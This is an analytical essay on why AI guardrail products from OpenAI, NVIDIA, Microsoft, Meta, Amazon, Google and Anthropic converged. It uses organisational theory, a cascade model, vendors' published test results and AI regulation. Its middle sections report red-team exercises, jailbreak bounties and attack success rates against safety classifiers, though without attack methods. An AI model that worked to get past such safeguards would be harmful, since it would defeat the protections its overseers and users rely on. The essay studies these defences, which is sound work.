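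But some departures from a standard are justified. Timmermans and Epstein also describe doctors who adjust diabetes guidelines to individual patients' needs and abilities. They conclude that loose, adaptable standards may work better than rigid ones, and that users often have to tinker with a standard to make it work at all. Similarly, a furniture shop would have a good reason to turn a violence filter down from its default setting if it kept blocking questions about nail guns.

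### Cities and hospitals

The classic test of these ideas concerns American city government. In the late nineteenth century, many cities gave jobs to political supporters. Reformers wanted civil-service rules requiring cities to hire by examination and protect staff from political dismissal. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) traced when cities adopted such rules between 1880 and 1935. They compared cities in states that required the reform with cities that were free to choose, and tested whether a city's characteristics, such as the make-up of its population, predicted when it adopted them.

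Cities adopted civil-service reform quickly where their state required it and gradually elsewhere. In states without a requirement, adoption before about 1915 depended on the characteristics of the city, which suggests that early adopters were trying to solve particular problems in their administrations. The same characteristics did not predict which cities adopted the reform later. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that people had by then come to expect civil-service rules of a proper city government, so cities adopted them whether or not they had the original problems.

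This pattern, in which early adopters solve problems and late adopters seek legitimacy, became very influential, but the evidence for the claim about late adopters is indirect. Tolbert and Zucker inferred late adopters' motive from the fact that certain variables did not predict those cities' behaviour, which could have happened for other reasons. The cities that had not yet adopted the reform may have been too similar for their differences to matter. Or the early cities' experience may have shown that the reform helped nearly every kind of city, in which case the late cities were learning.

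Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, came closer to telling learning from copying by examining what organisations did with a practice after adopting it. They studied TQM in more than 2,700 American hospitals, using surveys and archival records. TQM is a bundle of techniques from which a hospital can choose. A hospital customises if it selects the techniques that suit its own problems, and conforms if it takes the combination that most other adopters use.

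AcaWiki's *Customization or conformity?* lists their predictions. They expected later adopters to conform more, and conformity to go with greater legitimacy but lower efficiency. They also expected the effect of a hospital's connections, meaning the other hospitals in its alliances or under the same ownership, to depend on when it adopted TQM. An early adopter with more connections that used TQM would conform less, because it could learn from them how to adapt the programme. A late adopter with more such connections would conform more, because it would see from them what everybody expected.

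The results strongly supported the framework. Early adopters customised TQM to gain efficiency, while later adopters gained legitimacy by adopting the standard version. The finding about connections means that contact between organisations doesn't by itself show whether they are learning. If two guardrail vendors exchange staff and attend the same workshops, they may be sharing test results or just matching each other's features.

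The study also has a limit that matters for guardrails. Adapting a practice to local conditions suggests that somebody thought about it, but they may have been wrong, and the standard version may be standard because it works best. Nobody should fault a hospital, for example, for adopting the same hand-washing routine as its neighbours. Westphal and colleagues could address this because they measured efficiency separately. A comparison of AI vendors would likewise need to measure how well their guardrails work as well as how much they differ.

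Hospitals kept adopting quality programmes for years without establishing whether they worked. Nine years later, Alexander et al. (2006) still wrote that the effectiveness of hospitals' quality-improvement efforts "remains to be documented", particularly for organisational performance. So a practice can spread through thousands of organisations with scientifically trained staff faster than good evidence about it accumulates.

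### Where the theory failed

In *Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism*, Kraatz and Zajac (1996) looked for conformity among 631 private American liberal arts colleges from 1971 to 1986 and did not find it. These colleges had traditionally offered a general education in subjects such as history, literature and science. Professional norms favoured that tradition and prestigious colleges kept to it, but students increasingly wanted degrees that led to jobs. If legitimacy had been the dominant concern, most colleges should have kept their traditional programmes and copied the prestigious ones.

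Many did the opposite and added vocational and professional courses. Changes in student demand and local economic and demographic conditions strongly predicted which colleges changed. The colleges became less alike over the period and generally did not imitate their most prestigious peers. Those that broke with tradition did not lose enrolment or become less likely to survive as a result, and often did better.

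The colleges that Kraatz and Zajac studied had feedback that guardrail vendors mostly lack. A college that offered the wrong courses could see its unfilled places every September. The case therefore shows that organisations can resist strong institutional pressure when failure is visible and expensive, but not that they will when failure is hard to see. On features that buyers can observe, such as price and delay, guardrail vendors may well resist that pressure as the colleges did.

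Mark Kennedy and Peer Fiss (2009) returned to TQM in American hospitals and questioned the division of adopters into early problem-solvers and late conformists. They asked about motives more directly, separating economic aims from social ones and the hope of gain from the fear of loss. They found that economic and social motives occurred together. Early adopters tended to see TQM as an opportunity to improve both their performance and their standing, while late adopters tended to want to avoid losses in both.

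This is more plausible than hospital managers caring about results until some date and only about appearances after it. It also makes the question about vendors harder. A company that adds a jailbreak filter after all its rivals have done so may fear both that attackers will turn to the least protected product and that customers will think the company careless. The timing is consistent with either motive, and its managers may not distinguish between them. Late adoption is therefore poor evidence of empty imitation unless other evidence also suggests it.

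### When copying is the sensible choice

Copying can also be rational, even for a decision-maker who cares only about choosing correctly. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch (1992) showed this with a model of what they called information cascades, in which people sensibly ignore their own information because other people's earlier choices seem to outweigh it.

Suppose vendors decide one after another whether to add a filter. Before any trials, the filter is as likely to work as not. Each vendor runs a private trial that has a 70% chance of correctly showing whether the filter works. Vendors can see what earlier vendors chose, but not what their trials found. If the evidence for and against the filter is equal, the vendor tosses a coin.

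The first vendor has only its own trial, so it follows that. The second can work out the first vendor's result from its choice. If the second vendor's trial agrees, it makes the same choice. If the trial disagrees, the two results cancel out and the vendor tosses a coin. Assume that the filter does work. The first two vendors can then end up in three positions:

| First two vendors | Calculation | Probability |
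|---|---|---:|
| Both adopt | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) | 0.595 |
| Both decline | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) | 0.195 |
| One adopts, one declines | (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5) | 0.210 |

A third vendor that has seen two adoptions will adopt even if its own trial went badly. The first adoption shows that the first vendor's trial went well, and the second probably shows the same, although it might have come from a coin toss. Together they outweigh one bad trial, so the third vendor should still put the chance that the filter works at 57%. It would also have adopted after a good trial, so the fourth vendor learns nothing from its choice and is in the same position as the third. Every later vendor adopts as well, whatever the result of its own trial. Two refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. If the first two vendors split, their choices cancel out and the next pair starts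 afresh.

About 25% of cascades settle on the wrong choice (0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195)). The same calculation applies if the filter doesn't work, so about 25% of cascades would then end with everyone adopting it. A cascade is also almost certain to start within the first ten vendors, because the chance that all ten decide without starting one is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%.

Ten vendors in a cascade therefore choose correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 70% for one vendor acting alone. Their agreement is hardly stronger evidence than a single trial. If all ten had published their test results and followed the majority, they would have chosen correctly about 90% of the time. Each vendor in this model is honest and makes the best use of what it can see, but information is wasted because vendors see one another's products without the test results.

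The exact figure depends on the assumptions. If a vendor with balanced evidence followed its own trial instead of tossing a coin, the second vendor's choice would be more informative and only about 16% of cascades would go wrong. Real vendors differ in how well they test, and they can launch a filter cautiously and change it later. Complaints and incidents would gradually expose a bad choice where somebody notices them.

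Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasised. Suppose that two vendors have adopted, the rest are following, and an independent tester publishes an unfavourable result with the same 70% reliability. The next vendor whose own trial goes badly now has enough reason to decline. Its choice again depends on its trial, so later vendors can learn from what it does. One public test can break the cascade because everybody knows it rested on little information.

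Conformity for the sake of legitimacy should last much longer than a cascade when evidence turns against the practice. A vendor that keeps a filter because customers expect one has no reason to drop it after a bad test, unless the test changes what customers expect. Managers may also prefer a failure that their competitors share. If every vendor's filter misses the same attack, customers will probably blame the attacker or the state of the technology, but a vendor that had no filter would have to explain itself alone. Outsiders can't tell a vendor caught in a cascade from one protecting its reputation until such evidence appears.

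### Why similarity cannot settle the matter

Any of these explanations could fit the same market, and the shape of the adoption curve does little to distinguish them. A slow start followed by a rush could mean that good results came out and convinced everybody, that a cascade began, or that a large customer changed its purchasing rules. Telling the explanations apart requires observations for which their predictions differ.

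The table below shows what each of the four explanations for vendors' similarity predicts. Imitation here includes both rational copying and copying for appearances. Outside pressure includes professional norms when they work through published guidance.

| | Shared evidence | Imitation | Outside pressure | Shared engineering problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of evidence | Good results come before most adoptions | Adoptions follow rivals' launches; results come later, if at all | Adoptions cluster around new rules, guidance or purchasing terms | Adoptions follow the arrival of the problem, even among vendors with no contact |
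| Response to bad results | Vendors redesign the filter or narrow their claims | Little changes until a leading vendor moves, though a cascade may break quickly | The feature stays while somebody requires it | Vendors replace the detector but keep the check in the same place |
| Variation between users | Settings follow the measured risks of each use | The leader's categories and defaults recur where they fit badly | Products match on whatever auditors inspect and differ elsewhere | Checks sit in the same places but contain different filters |
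| Internal testing | Vendors compare the filter with no filter and with alternatives before launch | Vendors check that the feature matches a rival's | Tests produce the documents that the rule or customer asks for | Tests concentrate on speed, access and compatibility |
| Abandonment | Vendors drop a filter when something else tests better | Vendors drop it after the leaders do | Vendors drop it when the requirement ends | Vendors drop it when they gain access to a better point of control |

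These are tendencies, and a single observation will rarely be decisive. For example, results published after a launch would count against the shared-evidence explanation, but the vendor might have had good private results before the launch. Results published before a launch may have played no part in the decision. Timing is more informative when the evidence concerns the particular feature adopted. A good trial of a hate-speech filter wouldn't explain why vendors adopted a check on tool calls.

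Bad results should separate the explanations better, because a vendor must then decide whether to reconsider the design or only repair the failure. Suppose researchers publish an attack that gets past a filter 60% of the time. A vendor with any of the four motives might train its filter on that attack and announce that it had fixed the problem. A vendor that had adopted the filter on evidence would also want to know whether the repaired filter stops attacks it wasn't trained on, and would publish a weaker claim if it didn't.

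Customers can adjust their guardrails, so they may have changed a vendor's standard settings a great deal. A long menu of options shows only that they could. The hospital study suggests looking at which settings customers chose and whether those choices reflect their own risks. A furniture shop and a mental-health service should not have the same self-harm settings. If thousands of dissimilar businesses run the same defaults, probably few of them have investigated what they need.

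Internal tests would be the best evidence of learning, but they are the hardest to get. A vendor has clearly learned something if it compared a filter with no filter, measured false positives on ordinary traffic and rejected a worse alternative, even if it first got the idea from a competitor. Because a vendor might copy a practice first and test it later, researchers need to find out when the vendor ran its tests and whether a bad result could have stopped the launch.

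It is informative when a vendor abandons a practice, but vendors rarely abandon safety features. A vendor that learned its filter was useless might keep it anyway, because removing it could bring headlines about weakened protections and keeping it may cost only a fraction of a cent per message. A guardrail's survival for many years is therefore weak evidence that it works. A vendor that replaced one and published the comparison behind the decision would give outsiders a fairly direct view of its reasons.

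## What evidence was available when vendors adopted these designs?

If shared evidence explains why vendors' guardrails are alike, good test results should have been public before most vendors built their guardrails. Vendors' announcements are a sensible place to look for these results, because a company has good reason to advertise impressive ones. If an announcement includes no results, the company may still have run tests and kept the results private to protect customers' data or avoid helping attackers, but private results can't have persuaded its rivals.

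### What vendors published with each release

| Date | Release or announcement | Performance evidence public that day | Who produced it | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Scores on several datasets, and a public test set | OpenAI | No rate |
| April 2023 | NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails | None in the launch post | None | No rate |
| May 2023 | Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety (preview) | Use in Microsoft's own products | Microsoft | "Reduced", no rate |
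| October 2023 | Azure AI Content Safety (full release) | Endorsements | Two customers | No rate |
| December 2023 | Meta's Llama Guard | Scores on Meta's data and two public datasets | Meta | No rate in the paper's summary |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | Attack success with and without the filter, and attacks by outsiders | Anthropic and outside testers | 0.38 points more refusals |
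| June 2025 | Standard tier of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | Claims of better detection | Amazon | No rate |
| January 2026 | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Attacks on four successive designs | Anthropic and outside testers | 0.05% of traffic refused |

OpenAI's endpoint is a free service that classifies text for developers who use OpenAI's models. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced it with a technical paper and a test dataset. The paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), compares OpenAI's classifier with Perspective API, a Google service for spotting toxic comments. Both are scored from 0 to 1, and the score rises as a classifier finds more of the harmful text with fewer false alarms. On hateful text in OpenAI's own test set, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.80 and Perspective 0.69. On a set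 of toxic comments from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, Perspective did better on four of the five labels.

Markov and colleagues disclosed that only about 5% of their training examples were in languages other than English, and that their classifier could give text a higher hate score just because it contained the word "gay". But they published no false-positive rate at any setting a customer might use. That is a serious gap because the harms are so rare. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, so a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would raise about 100 false alarms in every 10,000 prompts, only about four of which would involve self-harm.

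NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails on 25 April 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023). NVIDIA's launch post explains how developers can keep a chatbot on topic, filter its answers and restrict its access to other software, but includes no test results. Those came in October, when Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, reported a trial with 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts on two OpenAI models:

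| Model | Filters | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| text-davinci-003 | None | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input only | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 | Input and output | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | None | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Input and output | About 99% | 2% |

The filters added 73 percentage points of protection to one model but only about six to gpt-3.5-turbo, which already refused most of the harmful prompts. So the 99% mostly reflects that model's own refusals. The trial was also small, and two wrongly blocked prompts out of 100 are consistent with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The harmful prompts came from an existing collection, so none had been adapted to get past NVIDIA's filters. Rebedea and colleagues advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety.

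Microsoft offered a different kind of evidence when Zarfati (2023), in *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, argued that the service's use in Bing and other Microsoft products demonstrated its reliability. Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023) also claimed that the service reduced false positives by taking context into account. Microsoft was evidently willing to risk its reputation on the filter and could presumably measure errors on Bing's traffic, but rivals and customers learned only that Microsoft was satisfied with it.

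Microsoft's announcement of the full release, *Announcing General Availability of Azure AI Content Safety* (Han, 2023), quoted endorsements from Shell and South Australia's education department, which had tried a chatbot with nearly 1,500 students. The department's head of digital architecture called the filter "a must-have", but the department was still evaluating the results of the trial, according to Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*.

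Microsoft has since argued that no single accuracy figure would suit every customer. Its *Transparency Note* says that performance depends on the customer's data and use, and advises customers to measure their own error rates, perhaps starting with 50 examples in each category. Microsoft could still publish results on a named dataset, as OpenAI did, even though a school and a games company will get different results. Testing 50 examples also gives only a rough estimate, since a customer who saw no false alarms in 50 harmless messages could still have a false-positive rate of almost 6%.

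Filters for attacks on the model came later. Microsoft previewed jailbreak detection in November 2023, according to *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*, and now sells attack detection as Prompt Shields. Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025) again claims fewer false positives without giving a rate. It also cites OWASP's ranking of LLM risks, which is a reason to want a defence but not evidence that Prompt Shields works.

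Meta published a paper with Llama Guard on 13 December 2023. The *Llama Guard* paper reports that the model matched or beat existing moderation tools on two public benchmarks, one of them OpenAI's test set. So OpenAI's published data helped a later vendor test its own product. The comparison was rough because each tool had its own categories, and a tool got credit in the overall scores for flagging harmful text even if it chose the wrong category.

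Current product pages give little more information. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* page describes adjustable confidence thresholds but gives no detection or false-positive rate for any of them. NVIDIA advertises up to 1.4 times better compliance for half a second of delay. That ratio is hard to judge without the original compliance rate, because the same improvement would take one application from 50% to 70% and another from 70% to 98%.

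The timing makes shared evidence a weak explanation for the first wave of products. OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta had all released guardrails by the end of 2023. Of the evidence they published with those releases, only OpenAI's was both substantial and early enough for the other three to have read before launching. It showed that a trained classifier could sort harmful text fairly well, which is a good reason to think a filter is feasible. But OpenAI had not tested whether an application with the filter did less harm than one without it. NVIDIA compared a chatbot with and without filters, but published the results six months after its own launch.

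### Where the harm categories came from

Websites were filtering hateful and sexual posts long before they had chatbots, and some vendors document the link between that filtering and their AI guardrails. Microsoft traces Azure AI Content Safety to an earlier service, Azure Content Moderator, and to its experience moderating Xbox forums and Bing. Zarfati recommended the new service for social media posts and multiplayer game chats as well as text written by AI. Markov and colleagues placed their work in the tradition of content moderation at companies such as YouTube and Reddit, and hoped others would use it as a blueprint.

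Meta was more critical of existing moderation tools. The *Llama Guard* paper calls them a reasonable starting point for guardrails, naming Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint and Microsoft's service, but objects that they do not distinguish between a user who asks for help and an AI that provides it, and that customers cannot change the policies the tools enforce. Meta's first list of harm categories had the familiar violence and hate, sexual content and self-harm, but also included weapons, drugs and criminal planning.

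NVIDIA documents its borrowing in more detail. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for training guard models. They chose core categories that overlapped with the lists from OpenAI, Perspective, Llama Guard and MLCommons, partly to make evaluation simpler. They also let annotators describe harms the list didn't cover, which produced nine more categories, including fraud, malware and manipulation. Adding these to the guard model's instructions made it better at separating safe from unsafe text, so the borrowed list, though a useful start, had left out harms that mattered.

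Only matching category names connect Amazon and Google to earlier work. Amazon's "insults" category matches a label in Jigsaw's comment data, and Google's hate, harassment and sexual categories match headings in OpenAI's 2022 list. Google Cloud gives no source for its categories, and two companies worried about insults could easily choose the same word independently.

Vendors could draw on a long history of online moderation, but OpenAI's experiments suggest that experience with public posts transfers poorly to what people type into a language model. Markov and colleagues trained a classifier on about 90,000 public examples, and it scored 0.06 on a scale of 0 to 1 for detecting self-harm in OpenAI's real traffic. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the score to 0.09. It reached 0.62 only when they added 60,000 labelled examples from the real traffic. A vendor could therefore quickly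 copy a rival's "self-harm" category, but detecting self-harm well would require data that the rival was unlikely to share.

### The best case for evidence-led adoption

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published much stronger evidence for one of its own guardrails. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They focused on universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a subject. They reasoned that a non-expert would need reliable help with many different steps to make such a weapon.

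The system starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many harmless and harmful conversations, which are then used to train two classifiers. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway through.

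Anthropic first tested a prototype by red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 of them actively took part, spending over 3,000 hours in two months. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody found a single method that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a better version.

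To test the improved version, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude with and without the classifiers. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

Attackers who can adapt are a harder test than a fixed set of prompts. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration of its classifiers to the public for a week and challenged participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was in some ways easier to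 beat than a real service, because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. But attackers have much longer than a week to work on a real service.

Anthropic kept testing and found further weaknesses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded by replacing the separate input check with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. This cost about 50% more than the old pair of classifiers, so they then added a cheaper first check that sends only suspicious conversations to the larger classifier. The final version also uses simple detectors that read the main model's internal states. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions:

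| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by red-teamers | Rate per 1,000 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Cheaper first check, then a larger classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final version, with detectors inside the model | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. That would be about 500 refusals per million harmless requests, compared with 3,800 extra refusals for the 2025 system.

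These savings are better established than the gain in security. If the final version had been as vulnerable as the original pair of classifiers, red-teamers would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in 1,700 hours of red-teaming. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version whose first check uses less compute.

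This closely matches what the shared-evidence explanation predicts. Anthropic compared its filter with no filter, measured the effect on ordinary users, and abandoned a design when another tested better. Anthropic ran the tests itself and benefits from good results, but it also paid outsiders to look for failures and published the successful attacks on its demonstration.

### Do Anthropic's results support the filters that cloud customers buy?

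Anthropic's first results came out more than a year after OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta had released their guardrails, so they cannot explain those vendors' decisions. The results could still justify the decisions after the fact, and they do support the general idea, since they show that a classifier outside the main model can stop many attacks that get past the model's own training.

The results apply much less clearly to a furniture shop's hate filter. Anthropic trained its classifiers for a narrow subject in which a written list can separate most permitted questions from forbidden ones. There is no clear boundary between hate or insults and ordinary rudeness, and vendors disagree about where hate begins. Anthropic also used an unusual measure of success, under which the system passes even if an attacker gets two of eight answers about chemical weapons, because that isn't a universal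 jailbreak. The shop's filter fails every time the chatbot sends a customer a hateful reply.

Google charges ten cents per million tokens (short pieces of text) for Model Armor after a free allowance. That low price doesn't necessarily mean the filter is poor, since the best version of Anthropic's filter is also its cheapest. This is partly because it reuses computations from inside Claude, which Anthropic can do because it runs the model. Model Armor works over a network connection with models from many developers, so it generally can't access their internal computations. A cloud vendor therefore can't assume that it would get the same protection at the same cost.

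Anthropic's later work is some evidence against the usual design. Most guardrail products check input and output separately, but Anthropic replaced that arrangement with a classifier that reads both together. The new classifier had less than half the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, although with only two vulnerabilities the comparison is uncertain. Google's service screens each prompt separately, so it cannot judge input and output together. Vendors that follow the evidence should at least be testing a combined classifier.

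### What vendors changed afterwards

A vendor's response to bad results can reveal more about its motives than its launch does. OpenAI later replaced its moderation model, and its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports that the new one is more accurate, especially outside English. The 2022 paper had named other languages as a weakness, so OpenAI appears to have been addressing a known fault.

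Amazon's revision is harder to interpret. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) announced a Standard tier that handles typing errors better, defends better against attacks and supports up to 60 languages, compared with three in the older Classic tier. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes Standard as "more robust" but gives no detection rate for either tier, so a customer can't tell how much protection the change adds or how much the older tier misses.

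On the same page, Amazon proposes Standard for customers whose grounding check blocks too many valid responses. This advice suggests that Amazon had learned about false positives, perhaps from customers. Complaints or internal tests could also have led it to support more languages. It may also, or instead, have been catching up with Microsoft, whose filter already officially supported eight languages in 2023. Amazon still sells the Classic tier, partly for customers who need time to migrate or have not yet retested their settings.

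Microsoft added spotlighting, its technique for encoding untrusted documents, to Prompt Shields in 2025. It might well have added this different kind of defence because it had found the limits of its detector, but its announcement doesn't mention a failed test. OpenAI and Amazon improved their detectors and left the checks where they were. Vendors facing a shared engineering problem would do that, but so might a vendor guided by evidence, if its tests showed that the detector was at fault.

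Anthropic has faced at least one public challenge since its latest paper, when a researcher claimed in June 2026 to have jailbroken its Claude Fable 5 model. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Outsiders can't check that review because only Anthropic has the records. But Anthropic has also published a list of the cybersecurity harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not designed to prevent, which is a narrower promise that outsiders can check.

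## How far do rules, standards and customers explain the similarity?

OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft had released guardrails by May 2023, when there was little published evidence that filters reduced harm. The main rules and professional guides on AI safeguards came later, and several don't call for filters. Outside pressure therefore explains the original design poorly. It better explains the features vendors added afterwards and why they keep them.

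### Which texts name a filter?

A rule or standard that names a filter pushes vendors directly towards the same product. Requiring only an outcome, such as resistance to attack, can have the same effect, because companies may choose a filter that an auditor can easily see.

OWASP first published its list of the ten main risks in LLM applications in August 2023. In the October revision, OWASP (2023) recommended five measures against prompt injection, none of which is an automated filter. Developers should give the model as few permissions as possible, require the user's approval for actions such as sending email, mark outside content as separate from the user's prompt, treat the model as an untrusted user, and check its inputs and outputs by hand from time to time. OWASP also advised developers to sanitise data so that models don't reveal secrets, which could have encouraged filters for personal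 data. But the ten risks did not include hateful or sexual text, so the list cannot explain why Amazon, Microsoft and Google all name those two harm categories.

Later editions moved towards filters. OWASP released the next one in November 2024, and SC Media, a security trade publication, lists input filtering among that edition's defences. For the 2026 edition, Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* mentions guardrails alongside restricted tool access and output validation. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP now considers the most effective approach to prompt injection to be assuming that somebody will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model can do and where its output can go. A vendor that followed this closely would put more work into permissions than into detecting attacks.

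The clearest instruction to install a filter comes from a US government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its voluntary profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), tells organisations to "implement content filters" against harmful, false, illegal or violent material, and says the filters can use fixed rules or machine-learning models to flag inputs and outputs. Vendors were already selling products that fit this description. The profile sets no minimum detection rate, and it warns that current tests of AI systems before release may be inadequate or may not match real use.

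The European Union's AI Act mostly specifies outcomes that systems must achieve. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against inputs designed to make a model fail. A detector or a better-trained model could help to meet that duty. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, so they can have affected existing guardrails only if vendors acted in anticipation. Vendors may have done so, since the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and large vendors plan ahead. This effect is hard to show, because the Act also requires logs and human oversight, which ordinary security practice would lead a vendor to offer anyway.

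The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the Code promise safeguards that are appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Filtering inputs or outputs is one of eight examples, and others include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and releasing a model to vetted users first. A developer could meet the requirement without a filter if its other safeguards were sufficient, and the Code recognises alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

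Few companies fall under that chapter. The experts who led the drafting assumed about 5 to 15, the makers of the most advanced models. It doesn't apply to the furniture shop, or to a cloud vendor that only sells filters for other companies' models. One of the eight examples could still affect the wider market, since it suggests that developers offer tools to help others reduce a model's risks. But Meta had already been giving away one such tool, Llama Guard, for more than a year and a half by then.

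Setting these texts beside the vendors' releases shows how often the product came first:

| Date | Vendor release | Rule or guide |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI's moderation endpoint | |
| April 2023 | NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails | |
| May 2023 | Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety (preview) | |
| August 2023 | | OWASP's first list; no automated filter for prompt injection in the October revision |
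| November 2023 | Microsoft's jailbreak detection (preview) | |
| December 2023 | Meta's Llama Guard | |
| July 2024 | | NIST's profile, which names content filters |
| November 2024 | | OWASP's 2025 edition, which recommends filtering |
| July 2025 | | EU Code of Practice, which gives filtering as an example |

The case for outside influence is strongest for attack detection. OWASP put prompt injection at the top of its list in August 2023 and counted jailbreaking as one form of it. Microsoft previewed a jailbreak detector three months later. The list may well have led customers to ask for a defence, but Microsoft did not get the design from OWASP. OWASP had not yet recommended a detector, and it added filtering to its advice a year after Microsoft's preview.

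Outside pressure would produce roughly the similarities seen in these products, but so would a shared engineering problem. The OWASP and NIST guidance names functions, such as filtering inputs, and the vendors' products are most alike in their functions. The guidance sets no threshold for hate and no maximum false-positive rate, and the vendors differ on both. The timing supports the engineering explanation for ordinary input and output filters, because vendors were selling them before anyone issued the guidance.

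### Rules that follow industry practice

Companies can also influence the rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals for advanced AI up to June 2026. They include six state bills, the EU's safety chapter and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to adopt a written safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks.

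CSIS finds that the bills that mirrored what companies already did became law, while the most demanding ones failed. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A year later he signed a much less demanding one that mainly requires them to disclose their precautions. Legislators in California and New York both considered mandatory outside evaluation and then removed it, although Illinois has since approved it. CSIS describes governments and companies as evolving together.

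The EU followed a similar course, with companies commenting on several drafts of the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) compared the third draft with what leading developers had already promised or done voluntarily. Such a comparison can show a regulator which demands are practical, but it also makes it hard to tell from a match between the Code and current products which caused the other.

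A rule drawn from existing practice can still have a large effect on later practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU's safety chapter could influence expectations around the world as a minimum standard. A developer that wanted to replace its filters would then have to persuade regulators as well as its own engineers. But such a rule can't explain why developers were already using the filters when it was drafted.

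These laws also cover a different set of harms from most commercial filters. According to CSIS, the US bills all cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control. The EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The cloud vendors' standard categories, such as hate and insults, are closer to those of social media moderation. Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons match the harms in these laws much more closely. Anthropic's promises to governments may have given it another reason to develop them, though it had already made a similar promise in its own safety policy.

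### Promises about company policy

Companies' promises have also become more alike. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to decide what level of risk was unacceptable and to plan what to do if a model approached it. Zhipu was the only leading Chinese developer among the first 16 companies to sign. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments.

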